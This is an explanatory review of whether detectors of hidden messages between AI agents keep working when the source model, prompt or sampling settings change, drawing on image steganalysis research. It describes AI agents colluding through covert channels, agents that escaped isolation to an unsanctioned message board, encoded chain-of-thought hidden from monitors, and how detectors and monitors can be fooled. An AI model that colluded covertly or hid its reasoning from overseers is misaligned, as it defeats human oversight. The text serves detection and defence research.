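# Whether detectors of covert messaging between AI agents survive a change of source model

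## Hidden messages, detectors and cover sources

Steganography is hiding a message inside something that looks innocent, such as a holiday photograph or a remark about the weather. Unlike encryption, which makes a message unreadable, it aims to conceal that the message exists. The innocent object is called a *cover*, and an object that looks like a cover but carries a message is called a *stego object*. *Steganalysis* is telling the two apart, usually without decoding anything. Most research on steganalysis has dealt with digital images. The problem has come up again for text that no human wrote, because large language models, the programs behind chatbots, now also work as agents that send messages, use tools and negotiate for their users.

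### The prisoners and the warden

The standard example of covert messaging is the prisoners' problem, which Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories posed in 1983. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. Their letters go through the warden, who delivers a letter only if he can read all of it and finds it harmless. So the prisoners have to hide the plan in letters that seem harmless.

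Simmons came to the problem of hidden messages from arms control. Under some schemes for verifying a nuclear test ban, the party hosting the communication channel could decrypt every report to check that it held only the agreed data. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains how such a check can fail. Suppose the sender has two secret keys, which turn the same report into two different ciphertexts, and both ciphertexts decrypt to that report. The host decrypts the ciphertext and correctly concludes that the report contains only the agreed data, but the receiver learns one extra bit from which ciphertext arrived. That bit is carried by the choice between two forms with the same meaning, and ordinary language offers that kind of choice in nearly every sentence.

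### Two cases with AI

Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, put AI agents in the cells. Collusion, in their terms, is coordination that departs from the rules the system's designer intended; *secret collusion* is collusion through hidden channels that look like innocuous ones. They also gave a short argument for why agents might end up doing it. Split an agent's objective into a main goal (profit, say) and a penalty for rule-breaking. Colluding helps with the main goal whether or not it is secret, and the penalty falls only on collusion that someone catches. Secret collusion therefore beats both honesty and open collusion. Nothing in this requires an intention to deceive, since training on a badly specified objective could be enough. (They rank honesty above open collusion as well, which does need a further assumption, that the penalty outweighs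 the gain.)

Their experiments used GPT-4 and five weaker models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and these mostly could not manage the more advanced hiding methods. This result is now dated, since Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) found in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* that recent models readily learn to pass on a hidden message.

*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) simulates a market in which three AI sellers and three AI buyers trade for ten rounds. Each seller may send the other sellers one message per round. In some runs, two sellers share a private rule that the second should hold its price if the first seller's message begins with S and lower it if the message begins with L. Everyone else sees a remark about the market.

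Agents can coordinate covertly without a code. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to run in isolation but found one another on an unsanctioned message board in July 2026 and posted over 70,000 messages and files there. The posts it quotes are terse but readable. The agents were using an unauthorised channel, which is a different problem from a code hidden inside an authorised one.

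The other case involves a single model. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check that text, the *chain of thought*, for signs of trouble. *Encoded reasoning* is reasoning text whose useful content the model can use but a monitor cannot read. The model is then both sender and receiver, at two points in the same text. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) points out that whether the reasoning counts as hidden depends on the monitor, since a more capable monitor may understand what a simple one misses.

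Terminology varies. Schulz and colleagues use "encoded reasoning" only for text that is openly illegible, and "steganographic reasoning" for hidden reasoning in text that passes for reasoning about another subject. They report that nobody had yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model.

### How a language model produces text

A monitor that looks for unusual text needs some idea of what usual text is, and for a language model that depends on more than the model. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a number $z_i$ for each token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the software around it converts these numbers into probabilities:

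$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts over.

$T$ is the *temperature*. Suppose there are only three candidate tokens, with values 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9% at temperature 1, and about 77%, 18% and 4% at 0.7. As the temperature approaches zero, the software picks the top token every time, which practitioners call greedy decoding.

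Many systems also *truncate* the list of tokens before drawing one. A common rule keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a set total, such as 90%, and discards the rest. At temperature 1, the first two tokens in the example reach 91%, so the third token's probability drops from 9% to zero.

The random draws come from a number generator that starts from a *seed*. The same seed, prompt, weights and settings should reproduce exactly the same text, but often they don't. Motwani and colleagues warned that the models they used did not sample fully deterministically. Tiny rounding differences between machines can change which token is picked when the choice is close, and the two texts diverge from that token on.

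So an operator can leave the model's weights alone, move the temperature from 0.7 to 1, and double how often the rarest of those three tokens appears. A detector that treats rare words as suspicious would then see about twice as many of them in perfectly innocent text. (This is arithmetic on a toy example. How far real detectors suffer from it is an empirical matter.)

### A score and a threshold

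A detector gives each text a score and flags it as carrying a hidden message when the score passes a threshold. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of innocent texts that it flags, and *recall* is the share of real cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a recall figure means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

Monitors made both errors in Denamganaï's market. One that saw only the first seller's messages flagged none of the 50 markets, with or without the code. Another that saw every seller's messages flagged nine of the ten markets in which nobody colluded.

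There is a best possible score, at least on paper. Let $p_0(x)$ be the probability that an innocent sender produces text $x$, and $p_1(x)$ the probability that a sender with a hidden message does. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, from which Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, start their analysis, concerns the ratio

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

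and states that no test with the same false-alarm rate catches more than a test that thresholds this ratio. The denominator describes innocent text. If the process behind the innocent text changes, so does the best score, and a detector tuned to the old denominator has no guarantee left.

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. AUROC needs no threshold, so it is convenient but a poor guide to how a detector behaves at a strict threshold. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) simulated committees of AI agents, some of which had secret instructions to steer a vote. They scored 1,000 attempts against 1,900 innocent discussions before any vote took place. Three of the detectors below are *activation probes*, small classifiers trained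 on the internal numbers, or activations, that a language model computes while it processes text.

| Detector in Mohsin and Rahman's committee test | AUROC | Recall at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained against innocent look-alikes | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Probe trained on agents' own choices to join or refuse | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Probe trained by an earlier published recipe | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| Text classifier based on word counts | 0.68 | 0.20 |

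An AUROC of 0.91 sounds excellent, and yet that probe misses more than half of the attempts. The word-count classifier ranks cases worse than the published recipe does and catches three times as many. The reason is that AUROC averages recall over every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100%, and the stretch below 1% makes up a hundredth of that average. A detector that caught nothing below a 1% false-alarm rate and everything above it would have an AUROC of 0.99. (These agents used a private channel rather than a code, and the best probe responded mostly to the instruction to collude. The figures illustrate the metrics; they don't measure anyone's success at steganalysis.)

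The 1% limit on false alarms matters because innocent messages can far outnumber those with hidden content. Suppose a system carries 100,000 innocent messages a day and ten that hide something. At a 1% false-alarm rate and a recall of 0.45, its operators get about 1,000 false alarms and four or five correct detections. Even 1% is lenient for a busy system, but stricter rates are hard to measure. Even after Mohsin and Rahman enlarged their innocent set to 3,894 discussions to test a rate of 0.1%, their estimate rested on about four false alarms.

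### The source of the covers

Image researchers call the process that produces objects without hidden messages a *cover source*. Mallet, Beneš and Cogranne (2024), in *Cover-source mismatch in steganalysis*, define it by the steps that acquire and process an object, the order of those steps, and all their parameters. For a language model, the equivalent is its weights, prompt, sampling settings and serving software.

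| | Camera | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The scene, especially how much texture it has | The prompt and the conversation so far |
| Device | Camera model and sensitivity setting | Weights, including any fine-tuning or compression |
| Chance | Sensor noise | The random draw of each token |
| Processing | Colour correction, filtering, resizing | Temperature, truncation, length limit |
| Output | JPEG compression | Serving software and its numerical precision |

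The camera column follows Mallet and colleagues, and pairing it with a language model is an analogy. Fully describing a language source takes many details. Mohsin and Rahman used Qwen3-14B with weights compressed to 4 bits, served by the program vLLM, without a separate thinking mode, at temperature 0.7 and with at most 512 tokens per message. Even with these settings fixed, they generated the text with one 4-bit format of the weights and recorded activations with another.

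Unlike an image analyst, a monitor who runs the language model and knows the prompt and settings can compute the probability of each token. Nobody can write down the exact probability of a photograph, and Mallet and colleagues stress that an image analyst can at best estimate the source. But a provider can replace a model or its system prompt overnight, and an outsider may not hear of it.

*Cover-source mismatch* is a difference between the source a detector was built on and the source it is used on. *Stego-scheme mismatch* is a difference in the hiding method or in how densely the message is packed. Neither is necessarily harmful, since some detectors cope with changes that ruin others. The damage can be severe on images, where Mallet and colleagues cite an experiment in which a change of camera raised the error rate from 15% to the level of random guessing. They attribute this to the weakness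 of the signal, because hiding a message often changes an image's statistics far less than switching sources does. The image results don't show whether text behaves the same way.

Some sources are harder than others even for a detector trained on them, so the raw error on a new source can be a misleading measure of how well a detector transfers. *Regret* corrects for this by subtracting the error of a detector trained on the new source. In a toy example from Mallet and colleagues, detectors trained and tested on the same source have error rates of 20% on source X and 35% on source Y. The X detector has an error rate of 38% on Y, a regret of 3 points, while the Y detector has an error rate of 33% on X, a regret of 13 points. The Y detector therefore has the lower error on its new source but the higher regret.

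### What the monitor can see

The monitor often has only text. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) explains that when agents belong to different organisations, none of the organisations can look inside another's models. That leaves messages, tool calls and their timing, and sometimes only some of these. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) argues that even when an overseer sees every message, agents can coordinate in ways indistinguishable from benign interaction.

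An operator that hosts the agents can also record their activations, as Rose and colleagues do with a probe on each agent. An outsider who reaches a closed model only through its provider's interface can't record them.

A monitor that has the model itself can run it to calculate how likely the model was to write a given message. Motwani and colleagues describe such a monitor, which sees each agent's internal state and can simulate the agent. They distinguish passive monitors, which only observe, from active ones, which can also insert messages or alter an agent's state.

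Finally, a monitor can look at what agents do after a message arrives. Only a seller that knows the S-and-L rule should react to the first letter of a remark. Denamganaï's test uses this difference, but the overseer must have logged every prompt and be able to replay the prompts, with the message reworded, to a fresh copy of the receiving model.

### When the source changes

Suppose an operator builds a detector on text from model A with settings $s$ and sets the threshold $\tau$ so that 1% of A's covers score above it. Model B with settings $t$ then replaces A, and the operator leaves the detector unchanged. What are these two probabilities now?

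$$\text{false-alarm rate} = P(\text{score} > \tau \mid \text{cover from } B, t)$$

$$\text{recall} = P(\text{score} > \tau \mid \text{stego object from } B, t)$$

Detector scores can shift in either direction. Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe, with its threshold set for 1% false alarms, from committee votes to code review and vice versa. It still ranked the examples well, with AUROCs of 0.994 and 0.966, but the false-alarm rate rose to 2.5% and 4.0%. When they instead told the agents in the prompt that a monitor was watching, scores fell for covers and stego objects alike, so false alarms nearly vanished and recall dropped from 0.87 to 0.71. These tests changed the task or the prompt but not the model. Resetting the threshold repaired much of the harm, and an operator can do that using only innocent text from the new source. But if the new source changes the order of the scores, so that covers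 and stego objects overlap where they used to separate, no threshold will restore the old recall at the old false-alarm rate.

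## What happened to image detectors when the camera or software changed

Detectors of hidden messages have failed on images from unfamiliar sources for roughly two decades. For most of that time, nobody had systematically worked out which part of a source caused the failures.

### A weak signal in a changing background

A typical modern method hides a message by changing some pixel values, or some coefficients in a JPEG file, by one. It makes these changes mostly in textured areas, where they look like noise. So a detector filters out most of the picture and examines the remaining noise, especially how the noise at one pixel relates to the noise at its neighbours.

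Ordinary image processing alters the same relations. Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation* that noise is independent from pixel to pixel when the sensor captures an image. Denoising then makes neighbouring noise values rise and fall together, while sharpening makes them move in opposite directions. Mallet and colleagues show a similar effect with three programs for developing raw camera files. Even with the simplest settings, the correlation between two of the image's frequency coefficients nearly reversed from one program to another.

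A hidden message disturbs these correlations much less. Abecidan and colleagues rely on this to estimate from the noise how a set of images was processed. They test their method on sets in which every image carries a dense message. In most other uses of image recognition, the pattern to be detected affects the image more than the equipment does, as a tumour affects a scan more than the scanner's settings do.

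In an invented example, a detector's scores for covers (images without a hidden message) follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and hiding a message raises the mean to 2. With the threshold at 1, the detector flags 16% of covers and misses 16% of images with a hidden message. If a new source raises every score by 3, the detector flags 98% of covers and misses almost no images with a hidden message. The average of the two error rates rises from 16% to 49%, about the same as random guessing.

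In that example, moving the threshold to 4 brings the error back to 16%. Real image detectors often fail in a way that no threshold can repair, and the usual error measure in this field makes that visible:

$$P_E = \min_{\tau}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\big(P_{\text{false alarm}}(\tau) + P_{\text{miss}}(\tau)\big)$$

The minimum runs over all thresholds $\tau$, and researchers normally find it using the labelled test images themselves. A uniform shift of the scores therefore leaves $P_E$ unchanged. If $P_E$ climbs towards 50% on a new source, the detector no longer ranks stego objects above covers. (It also means that $P_E$ is generous. An operator in the field has no labelled stego objects from the new source with which to pick the best threshold.)

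### Measuring the damage

Here $\varepsilon_{AB}$ is the error of a detector trained on source A and tested on source B. Mallet and colleagues build five measures from such errors. The last two columns show the values for their two toy sources, X and Y, whose regrets of 3 and 13 points were mentioned earlier.

| Measure | Definition | Trained on X, tested on Y | Trained on Y, tested on X |
|---|---|---|---|
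| Intrinsic difficulty of the test source | $\varepsilon_{BB}$ | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Source inconsistency | $\varepsilon_{AB}$ | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Regret | $\varepsilon_{AB}-\varepsilon_{BB}$ | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Relative regret | $(\varepsilon_{AB}-\varepsilon_{BB})/\varepsilon_{BB}$ | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Cover-source generalisation error | $\varepsilon_{AB}-\varepsilon_{AA}$ | 0.18 | −0.02 |

Regret and generalisation error rank the two detectors in opposite order. The X detector's error nearly doubles when it moves to Y, mostly because Y is a hard source. The Y detector appears to improve slightly when it moves to X, so an operator might conclude that it transfers well, even though its regret is larger. Anyone deciding whether to retrain needs the regret, because generalisation error only measures whether a detector does worse than it did before the move.

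Guessing gives an error of 50%, which limits regret to about 15 points on Y and 30 on X. A small regret on a hard source may therefore mean that the detector has failed completely. Dividing regret by the intrinsic difficulty doesn't really fix this, because relative regret becomes very large on sources where the matched error is close to zero.

The asymmetry in the toy example is typical of real sources, according to Mallet and colleagues. This makes it hard to predict the damage from a distance between two sources, since the distance from X to Y usually equals the distance from Y to X, but the regrets differ. Regret also depends on the detector. Two detectors can separate the same covers from the same stego objects equally well and still have different decision boundaries, perhaps only because their training began from different random weights. One can then work well on a neighbouring source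 while the other produces many false alarms there.

### From BOSS to ALASKA

The whole field encountered this problem in 2010, during a contest called BOSS (Break Our Steganographic System). The organisers made the training images by processing raw camera files with a single script. They included some images in the test set from a camera that wasn't used for the training set, and every competitor's detector did much worse on them.

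*The Cover Source Mismatch Problem in Deep-Learning Steganalysis* (Giboulot, Bas and colleagues, 2022) points out that the contest images from the unfamiliar camera had also been JPEG-compressed twice, and the others only once, though accounts of the contest usually stress the camera. BOSS therefore showed that mismatch hurts detection, but not which kind of mismatch was responsible. Most research over the following years still used the contest's database, BOSSbase, which holds 10,000 greyscale images from seven cameras.

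In *Steganalysis into the Wild*, Giboulot, Cogranne and Bas (2018) used a working rule that two sets of images share a source if detectors perform comparably on both. By this rule, the software that turned the raw file into a finished picture mattered more than the sensor or how the photographer took the shot. They also introduced the idea of intrinsic difficulty, because some kinds of processing made messages easier or harder to find even when the source did not change.

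Giboulot, Cogranne and colleagues then varied the factors systematically in *Effects and Solutions of Cover-Source Mismatch in Image Steganalysis* (2020), using several hiding methods and kinds of detector. This study is the source of the example mentioned earlier, in which a change of camera reduced a detector to guessing. An unfamiliar camera can therefore make a detector useless by itself, even if unfamiliar processing generally does more harm.

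All of this work used detectors built on hand-designed statistics. Two further contests, both called ALASKA, made it look outdated. Their organisers wanted as much variety as possible, and the resulting collection has 80,000 images from 479 sensors. Deep neural networks did very well on it, with few false alarms, so it would have been reasonable to conclude that they could handle images from any source.

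Giboulot and colleagues tested that conclusion in a 2022 study. For each source, they took 10,000 greyscale JPEG covers from the ALASKA collection, made a stego version of each with the J-UNIWARD method, and trained an EfficientNet-b3 network on 70% of the pairs. They tested every network on every source. When the sources were five cameras with identical processing, the regret was nearly always above 5 points.

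Switching cameras also raised the error much more in one direction than in the other. Images from a Nikon D610, the best camera of the five, were the easiest to analyse, with a matched error of 1.6%. A network trained on images from a Panasonic compact had an error of 2.7% on them. The network trained on the Nikon's images had an error of 22.1% on the Panasonic's, where the matched error was 6.0%, and 44.3% on those from a Canon set to high sensitivity. This is probably because the Nikon's images are nearly free of noise, so messages stand out in them, and a network trained only on them does not learn to tell a message from noise.

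### Which changes did the most harm

Mallet and colleagues pooled relative regrets from five papers and sorted their causes into six groups, in the order they arise: scene content, device, colour, filtering, resizing and JPEG compression. Later causes tend to do more damage, and compression does the most. The 2022 experiments measured the damage from several of these groups.

*Scene content* has a moderate effect. Giboulot and colleagues took images from one Sony camera and separated smooth scenes from heavily textured ones. Networks trained on smooth scenes had regrets of about 12 points on textured ones. Networks trained on textured scenes had regrets on smooth ones of 6 points for sharpened images and 1 point for denoised images. Mallet and colleagues report the same pattern from older work, in which textured images were harder to learn from but detectors that did learn from them transferred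 better.

*Device* covers the camera model and its settings. To isolate the effect of ISO sensitivity, which makes images noisier as it rises, the 2022 study used photographs of exactly the same scenes taken with one Leica at different ISO settings. Regrets reached 9.7 points. In a second set of scenes, a network trained at one ISO setting did about 2 points better on images from the neighbouring setting than the network trained at that neighbouring setting. Mallet and colleagues report that aperture and exposure time have little effect.

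A camera sensor records one colour at each pixel, and software fills in the other two in a step called demosaicking. On Canon images, a network trained on the simplest demosaicking algorithm had an error of 0.1% on images processed the same way and 49.5% on images processed with another common algorithm. The camera, its settings and the scenes stayed the same. A network trained on the second algorithm had an error of only 1.5% on that algorithm's images, so they weren't hard to classify in themselves. On Nikon images, the same switch raised the error to 13.3%. This difference between cameras may be why researchers disagree about how much demosaicking matters. Abecidan and colleagues do not count demosaicking among the primary causes of such increases in error.

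*Filtering* means operations such as sharpening and denoising. On iPad images, a network trained with default processing had a regret of 3.5 points when the software also sharpened the images gently, and 28 points when it denoised them strongly. Default processing already preserves edges and detail, so gentle sharpening only enhances them a little more, while denoising smooths them.

The effect of *resizing* depends on the method. Cropping leaves the remaining pixels untouched. Resampling, a strong cause of mismatch, computes new pixels by blending old ones, which smooths away texture. However, shrinking images from two mismatched sources can make them more alike.

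JPEG compression, usually the last step in the pipeline, harms detection the most. Abecidan and colleagues note from earlier work that even a slight error in the assumed quality setting can ruin a detector's accuracy. Late steps matter more, plausibly because each step alters the noise left by earlier ones and the detector receives only the final image.

This ranking is rough because the five papers used different set-ups and mostly varied one step at a time, although the steps interact. The figure for colour is high partly because one paper reported very low matched errors, which inflate relative regret. In the 2022 tables, three of the mismatched networks had regrets of about 14 points on gently sharpened Canon images, or 0.4 times the matched error. In the demosaicking example above, the regret was 48 points, or 32 times the matched error. The detectors were about as accurate as guessing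 in all four cases, but relative regret was much lower on the sharpened images because their matched error was already 36%.

The study's best-known figure, a regret of 49 points from processing alone, also deserves some suspicion. It comes from networks trained on aggressively sharpened images from three of the cameras. Those networks never learned to detect messages even in images from their own source, so they would be guessing on any other source too. The demosaicking result is a better example of the effect of processing, because that network was almost perfect on its own source.

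The analyst's software can also cause a mismatch. In *The Effect of the JPEG Implementation on the Cover-Source Mismatch Error*, Beneš, Hofer and Böhme (2022) compared two versions of libjpeg, a widely used free library for reading and writing JPEG files. They varied the version separately for the sender, who makes the images, and for the analyst, who must decompress them before computing any statistics. The sender's version hardly mattered. When the analyst trained a detector with version 7 and then used version 6b, the error rose from 30% to 50%. The false-alarm rate stayed at 31%, but the detector now missed 70% of stego images instead of 30%, so it flagged them no more often than covers.

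The opposite switch, from 6b to 7, left the average error at 29%, but false alarms rose from 29% to 44% while misses fell from 29% to 13%. Anyone who had to keep false alarms rare would have noticed the increase at once, though the average doesn't show it.

By analogy, an operator could break a monitor of AI agents by updating the software that computes its inputs, even if the agents haven't changed. This is an inference from one older type of image detector and one hiding method, but the problem is easy to check for. The inference would apply most directly to monitors that process text through their own language model.

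### The claim that neural networks are immune

The idea that neural networks might avoid the problem predates the ALASKA contests. In *Deep learning is a good steganalysis tool when embedding key is reused*, Pibre, Pasquet and colleagues (2015) trained a network on BOSSbase and tested it on 1,008 images from six cameras not used for BOSSbase. The network's error fell from 7.4% to 5.2%, while the error of an established detector based on hand-designed statistics rose to almost 50%. They described the network as naturally robust to mismatch.

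The result depended on the condition in the title, that the sender reuses the key. In many hiding schemes, a secret key helps determine the pseudo-random choice of which pixels to change. If the sender uses the same key for images of the same size, some positions change in nearly every stego image and others never do. A network can learn these positions, which are the same whatever camera took the picture. Pibre and colleagues raised this explanation alongside the more hopeful one that their network had found features independent of the source. They also ran a test with a new key for each image, which can tell the two explanations apart.

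| Error in Pibre and colleagues' tests | BOSSbase | Six unseen cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed statistics, key reused | 24.7% | 48.3% |
| Network, key reused | 7.4% | 5.2% |
| Same type of network, new key for each image | 45.3% | 42.1% |
| Larger network, new key for each image | 38.1% | 49.0% |

Without the repeated key, the network barely beats guessing on either set. The larger network learns something about BOSSbase, but what it learns doesn't help at all on images from the new cameras. The drop in error from 7.4% to 5.2% isn't evidence of special robustness, because the new images had less texture, which makes them easier, and regret can't be computed without a network trained on them. So the network was robust to a change of source because the sender, by mistakenly repeating the key, had supplied a signal that did not depend on the source.

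Later networks that detect messages under fresh keys also lose accuracy when the image source changes. Singh, Sur and Mitra (2021), in *Multi-Contextual Design of Convolutional Neural Network for Steganalysis*, used random keys and reached an error of 7.6% on BOSSbase after training on BOSSbase and a similar collection. When they trained the same design on ImageNet, a large and varied set of photographs, its error on BOSSbase was 39.4%, a regret of about 32 points. The reverse transfer, to ImageNet, gave an error of 47.3%. The image sets differ in many ways, so this comparison can't identify a cause. The 2022 experiments found large regrets when only the processing changed.

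A finding by Giboulot and colleagues helps explain the good results at ALASKA. Their network handled varied sources well if its training data included them, and training on a mixture of sources led to much lower regrets. It did badly on sources missing from its training data. Success on a diverse benchmark therefore shows that a detector can handle variety it was trained on, but is little evidence that it can handle new sources.

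### When the hiding method changes

Mallet and colleagues explain stego-scheme mismatch by treating a hidden message as a small shift in an image's statistics. Changing the hiding method changes the shift's direction, and changing the message's density changes its size. The mismatch matters more when the message is sparse or the method is hard to detect.

Singh and colleagues trained their network on each of four hiding methods and tested it on all four. They kept the message density constant and took the cover images from the same collections throughout.

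| Error by training method (rows) and test method (columns) | WOW | S-UNIWARD | HILL | MiPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WOW | 7.6% | 14.8% | 33.0% | 28.5% |
| S-UNIWARD | 10.8% | 9.1% | 25.0% | 21.0% |
| HILL | 16.3% | 27.6% | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| MiPOD | 14.1% | 15.8% | 18.1% | 14.4% |

The diagonal shows the errors for networks trained and tested on the same method. A network trained on WOW, the easiest method to detect, has an error of 33.0% on HILL, a regret of 19 points. Singh and colleagues conclude that it is better to train on a hard method and test on an easy one. Their network trained on MiPOD supports this, with no regret above 7 points, but the one trained on HILL does not. HILL is nearly as hard to detect as MiPOD, yet that network has a regret of more than 18 points on S-UNIWARD. The direction in which a method shifts the images seems to matter at least as much as the size of the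 shift.

None of these errors approaches 50%, unlike the worst results for a change of cover source. But the four methods all minimise some estimate of visible or statistical damage, so they tend to change similar parts of an image. A method built on another principle could lead to higher errors.

If the detection threshold is fixed, a new hiding method changes only recall, because the covers are the same and so the false-alarm rate is too. A new cover source can change both rates. A sudden rise in alarms may therefore indicate that the source has changed, but an unfamiliar hiding method can make a detector useless without changing how often it flags innocent material.

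### Covers from image generators

Programs that generate pictures from a text prompt are a new kind of cover source, and a sender might choose one because detectors have not been trained on its output. *Are Deepfakes a Game Changer in Digital Images Steganography Leveraging the Cover-Source-Mismatch?* (2024) is an initial study of this idea. A master's thesis by Pristauz-Telsnigg, *How synthetic images effects modern steganalysis*, followed, covering four generators, two hiding methods and three JPEG quality settings.

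The first experiment in the thesis applied publicly available networks, trained on real ALASKA photographs, to the generated images. With the J-MiPOD hiding method at the highest JPEG quality, the errors were between 44% and 47%. Pristauz-Telsnigg attributes this mainly to cover-source mismatch. But the same network also had an error of 47% on ALASKA photographs, so its errors on generated images aren't enough to establish that the change of source caused them.

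In a second, more informative experiment, Pristauz-Telsnigg fine-tuned a separate network for each generator and tested each network on all four. At the highest quality, the network for Stable Diffusion 1.5 had an error of 12% on that generator's images. The networks for the other three generators had errors of 30% to 33% on the same images, which are regrets of 17 to 21 points. The Stable Diffusion network had regrets of only 2 to 6 points on the other generators' images. Stable Diffusion was the hardest of the four sources and also the best one to train on, much as textured photographs were for cameras.

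These regrets are probably too large. The thesis scored 10,000 images for each generator and quality setting but held back only 3,000 across all three settings for testing, so the matched errors must have been calculated using many images the network had trained on. This should affect the comparison between quality settings less. At the lowest quality, where heavy compression makes messages easier to find, the other networks' regrets on Stable Diffusion shrank to about 5 points.

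Of the image experiments, this one is the closest to replacing one language model with another, because the covers come from trained models and the detector is tested on a model it was not built for. The result still concerns only pixels and JPEG files. It adds to the camera experiments by showing that artificial covers differ between generators, so a detector trained on one generator may not work on another.

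## What changes when the text comes from another language model

Experiments on hidden messages in text are much coarser than those on images, where researchers could change one step of a source and hold the rest fixed. Most text experiments train a detector on one collection of texts, such as film reviews, and test it on another, such as tweets. Few test a detector directly across models, and none of the experiments below trains one on text from one current language model and tests it on text from another, which is the case an operator of AI agents has most reason to worry about.

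### The parts of a language-model source

An operator can change a language-model source in at least eight ways. Three of these are *fine-tuning* the model (training it further on a smaller set of texts), changing its *system prompt* (the operator's standing instructions), and *quantizing* it (storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory).

| Part of the source | What a change does to innocent text | Effect on detection in published tests discussed here |
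|---|---|---|
| Weights | Alters the probability of every next token | Tested only together with a change of topic |
| Fine-tuning | Moves those probabilities towards the new training texts | Tested only together with a change of topic |
| System prompt | Alters tone, format and length | Tested on activation probes, not on text classifiers |
| Topic | Alters the vocabulary and how predictable the text is | Tested several times, often with large losses |
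| Temperature | Makes rare tokens rarer when it falls | Not tested separately |
| Truncation | Removes the rarest tokens altogether | Not tested separately |
| Quantization | Alters every probability, usually a little | Not tested |
| Serving software | Alters rounding, which can tip a close choice between tokens | Not tested |

The entry for system prompts refers to Mohsin and Rahman's committees of agents, where a warning that a monitor was watching lowered a probe's recall.

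Quantization and serving software are easy to overlook because they can change while the model's name stays the same. Besides the rounding differences between machines mentioned earlier, *STEALTH* (2026) lists numerical precision and quantization as things that change the results for the same model and text. Results can differ even on a single machine, depending on whether it generates a text token by token or scores the finished text in one pass. A hosted model's next-token probabilities can vary between two identical requests, according to work reviewed in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026). These differences are probably small compared with the effect of a change of topic, but the difference a hidden message makes can also be small.

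Fine-tuning makes this difficulty worse. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) proves that a model can encode large messages while its output shifts no more than it would under ordinary fine-tuning.

### A change of temperature next to a hidden message

Suppose a model gives three candidate tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 raises each probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescales the results so that they add up to 1, which gives about 0.57, 0.28 and 0.15. The usual measure of how far the new probabilities $q$ lie from the old ones $p$ is the *KL divergence*:

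$$D(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Here it comes to about 0.017 bits per token.

A sender can instead leave the temperature at 1 and hide a message. One common method, Huffman coding, gives each candidate token a string of bits, with shorter strings for more likely tokens. Here the strings are 0, 10 and 11, and the sender picks whichever token matches the next bits of the message. An encrypted message looks like a series of coin flips, so the three tokens appear with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The divergence from the original distribution is about 0.015 bits, slightly less than the innocent change of settings produced.

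Truncation moves it much further. With a cut-off at 80%, the third token disappears.

| Text | Token probabilities | KL divergence from the first row | Average surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers, temperature 1 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0 | 1.49 bits |
| Covers, temperature 0.7 | 0.57, 0.28, 0.15 | 0.017 bits | 1.41 bits |
| Covers, truncated at 80% | 0.63, 0.38, 0 | 0.32 bits | 1.28 bits |
| Stego objects, Huffman coding | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.015 bits | 1.51 bits |

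The last column gives the average surprisal, a crude score that a detector might use. The *surprisal* of a token is $-\log_2 p_i$, with $p_i$ taken from the first row, so rarer tokens have higher values. Lowering the temperature reduces the average by about 0.08 bits, while the message raises it by only about 0.03, although the two KL divergences are nearly equal. Because the two shifts have opposite signs, whether the operator raises or lowers the temperature matters a great deal.

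Suppose the operator built the detector using covers generated at temperature 0.7, and it flags any text whose average surprisal exceeds 1.46 bits. For simplicity, assume each text has 1,000 tokens, each chosen from the same three options. The detector then flags fewer than one cover in a thousand and almost every stego object. If the operator raises the temperature to 1, the detector flags about 94% of covers.

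A new threshold fixes only part of this problem, because the change of temperature also makes stego objects intrinsically harder to distinguish from covers. The stego objects are the same Huffman strings at both temperatures, but the covers' average has moved closer to theirs, shrinking the gap from 0.11 to 0.03 bits. If the operator resets the threshold for 1% false alarms, recall at this length is only about 30%.

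Real detectors use far more than one number, and real choices vary from token to token. The example shows only that a setting operators routinely adjust can change what a detector measures as much as a hidden message can.

### How text steganalysis works

The oldest detection methods dealt with senders who edited an existing text, for instance by choosing between synonyms according to the secret bits. Such senders use uncommon synonyms more often than other writers do. Analysts counted such features by hand and gave the counts to a simple classifier.

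Most newer hiding methods generate the text from scratch. At each step the language model generates candidate tokens, and the secret bits determine which one the sender uses. Detectors have no original to compare with, so they look for word choices that are a little too predictable or not predictable enough.

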